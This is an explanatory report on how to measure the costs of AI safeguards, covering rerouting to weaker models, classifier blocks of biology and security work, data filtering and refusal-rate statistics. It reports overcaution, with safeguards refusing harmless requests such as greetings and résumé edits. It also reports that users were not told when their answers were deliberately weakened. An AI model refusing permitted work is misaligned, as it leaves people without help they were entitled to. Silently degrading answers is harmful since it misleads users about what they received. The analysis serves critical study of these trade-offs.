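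A question about how a disease spreads through a building's ventilation could come from an engineer or from someone planning an attack. A model trained to judge intent has to guess which, and if it guesses wrong, it will refuse the engineer or tell the attacker everything. A model trained with safe-completions can explain how filters and fresh air reduce infection while leaving out details that would mainly help someone spread the disease.

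OpenAI compared GPT-5's reasoning version with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and also ran controlled experiments. It reports better safety, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, less severe remaining unsafe answers, and substantially more helpful answers overall. The system card describes these results without numbers and refers readers to a separate paper, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The controlled experiments are better evidence of the training method's effect, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

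The method makes refusal rates less informative, because the engineer's partial answer may not count as a refusal. Evaluators have to grade how helpful the answer is, as they do with partial refusals in academic tests. The unsafe rate also wouldn't reflect the drop in severity.

### When a weaker model answers

Claude Fable 5 introduced another alternative to refusal. When its classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Someone with a harmless question usually got a fluent and perhaps good answer, so a refusal rate would not measure any drop in quality from the switch.

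When a company sends flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, the loss in performance from wrong flags depends on how much worse that model is at the task. Suppose the stronger model succeeds at 70% of the company's tasks and the weaker one at 55%, and the classifiers wrongly flag 1% of the tasks. Out of 10,000 tasks, sending the flagged ones to the weaker model loses 15 successes, while refusing them would lose 70. The company would overstate the loss if it counted the rerouted tasks as refusals, and miss it if it counted them as ordinary answers. It could measure the loss directly by giving both models a sample of the benign requests that its classifiers had flagged.

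For one category of request, help with developing advanced language models, Anthropic at first did not tell users when its safeguards were applied. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes a system card passage about measures Anthropic had added to make Claude less effective at such work, which includes designing training infrastructure. According to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, the card listed altered prompts, steering vectors and a light form of fine-tuning as possible methods. This is a rare public example of a company planning to use activation steering in a commercial product, in this case to reduce the model's ability on purpose.

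Anthropic expected the measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would be affected. They may send much more than average, which would lower the share, but the overall figure is a poor guide to what a typical affected customer would experience.

Willison reported that Anthropic apologised after widespread criticism and said it would visibly send these requests to Opus 4.8 as well. Customers who connect their own software to the model would get a reason for each refusal. Users can notice and report a mistaken switch when it is visible, but if they get a deliberately weakened answer, they may conclude that the model is bad at the task.

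### Security and biology researchers

Soon after Fable 5's launch, users began to report that its safeguards had blocked harmless requests. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists several complaints filed with Anthropic. One person wanted help editing a résumé for a security architect job, and another asked Anthropic to allow work on laboratory management software. Such reports show which kinds of work the safeguards disrupted, but not how often, because most people whose requests are blocked never report it.

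The rate in that headline is per session, so it can't be compared with a rate per request. If each request has a 0.1% chance of a block, a session of 50 requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one. People who use a model for long programming tasks can run into blocks fairly often even when the rate per request looks negligible.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, August 2026) reports that Anthropic later made these safeguards less strict, cutting biology blocks by about 85%. Anthropic says it described permitted uses in more detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and research with both beneficial and dangerous uses.

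The size of the cut suggests that many of the original blocks were unnecessary by Anthropic's own standards. But a relative figure doesn't show how many researchers were affected, since blocks could have fallen from 1% of biology requests to 0.15% or from 20% to 3%. To judge the trade-off, a reader would also need the share of dangerous requests the classifier caught before and after the change.

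Constantin reports that the safeguards still bar certain work in virology and toxicology. A vaccine researcher with a legitimate request that falls under this rule cannot use the model for it. A company's over-refusal rate would not include this refusal, because the rate measures errors against the company's own policy and the classifier did what Anthropic intended. The policy's effect on legitimate work has to be measured separately, for instance by asking researchers in the field which of their ordinary tasks they can no longer use the model for.

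Anthropic offers such users verified access. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. This eases the burden of the safeguards for those it accepts, but applying takes time, and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify. Useful figures would include the number of applications, the share accepted and the average wait.

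### Removing knowledge during training

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. For example, a company might leave out cyberattack material and find that the model scores lower on a hacking test.

The change would be meant to lower the score, so the drop would measure the safety benefit more than the cost. But defending computer systems requires much of the same knowledge as attacking them. A test of the cost would compare models trained with and without the material on tasks such as finding and repairing flaws in a company's own software. A refusal rate would miss any loss, because a model that lacks the knowledge will usually attempt the task and do it badly.

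Filtering training data has an advantage for models whose weights anyone can download. Users who run the model themselves can leave out a separate classifier, but they can't restore missing knowledge without further training. However, Sharma and colleagues point out that filtering is inflexible. Anthropic could retrain its biology classifier within weeks of complaints, whereas a company that has filtered out too much may have to train the model again.

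### Live traffic and fixed tests

Live traffic is the only direct way to find out how often a safeguard interrupts ordinary use. If a safeguard blocks 0.05% of requests, or 1 in 2,000, a fixed set of 1,000 typical prompts would most likely show no blocks or one. Estimating such a rate to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 190,000 requests, which a large company may receive within minutes.

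Mistaken blocks are hard to count because nobody has labelled the traffic as harmful or benign. The 0.05% of traffic blocked in Cunningham and colleagues' study includes requests that the system was right to block, so it is only an upper limit on mistaken blocks. The company could estimate their rate by having people read a random sample of the blocked requests. If 120 out of 200 were benign, the rate of mistaken blocks would be about 0.03% of traffic. Privacy rules may limit such reading, and outsiders can't repeat it.

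Refusal rates can also change because the traffic changes. If a new model attracts more chemists, its refusal rate can rise even though the classifier is the same. People who expect a refusal may stop asking or move to another service, which lowers the rate even though fewer people are getting help from the model. To separate a change in the safeguard from a change in its users, a company can run the old and new versions of the safeguard on the same requests.

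A fixed test set avoids these problems because the prompts stay the same and people can check the labels in advance. It can also concentrate on groups that are rare in overall traffic, as the chemistry questions did. But its refusal rate depends on which prompts were chosen, so it doesn't show how often a model refuses in ordinary use. OpenAI uses both approaches to measure forbidden content. In the GPT-5.5 card, it reports results on difficult conversations and estimates how often forbidden content would appear in a sample that resembles real traffic. Using both approaches would also work for measuring over-refusal.

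### Why perplexity and BERTScore rarely appear

The companies' choice of safeguards probably explains much of why their reports omit perplexity and BERTScore. A classifier that blocks some replies and leaves the rest untouched can't make the remaining text less fluent. Refusals and answers from a slightly older model are also fluent. Perplexity is most useful for detecting the garbled text that strong activation steering can produce, and a company would notice such text long before release.

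Perplexity is also awkward to use with the most capable models, because an outside scoring model is likely to be weaker than the model under test and its predictions are then a poor standard. BERTScore needs a reference answer, and the previous model's answers are poor references when the new model is supposed to improve on them.

Companies can use task tests and pairwise comparisons instead. A test of the finished work would also have checked the hidden safeguards planned for Fable 5 better, because a deliberately weakened answer can still read smoothly.
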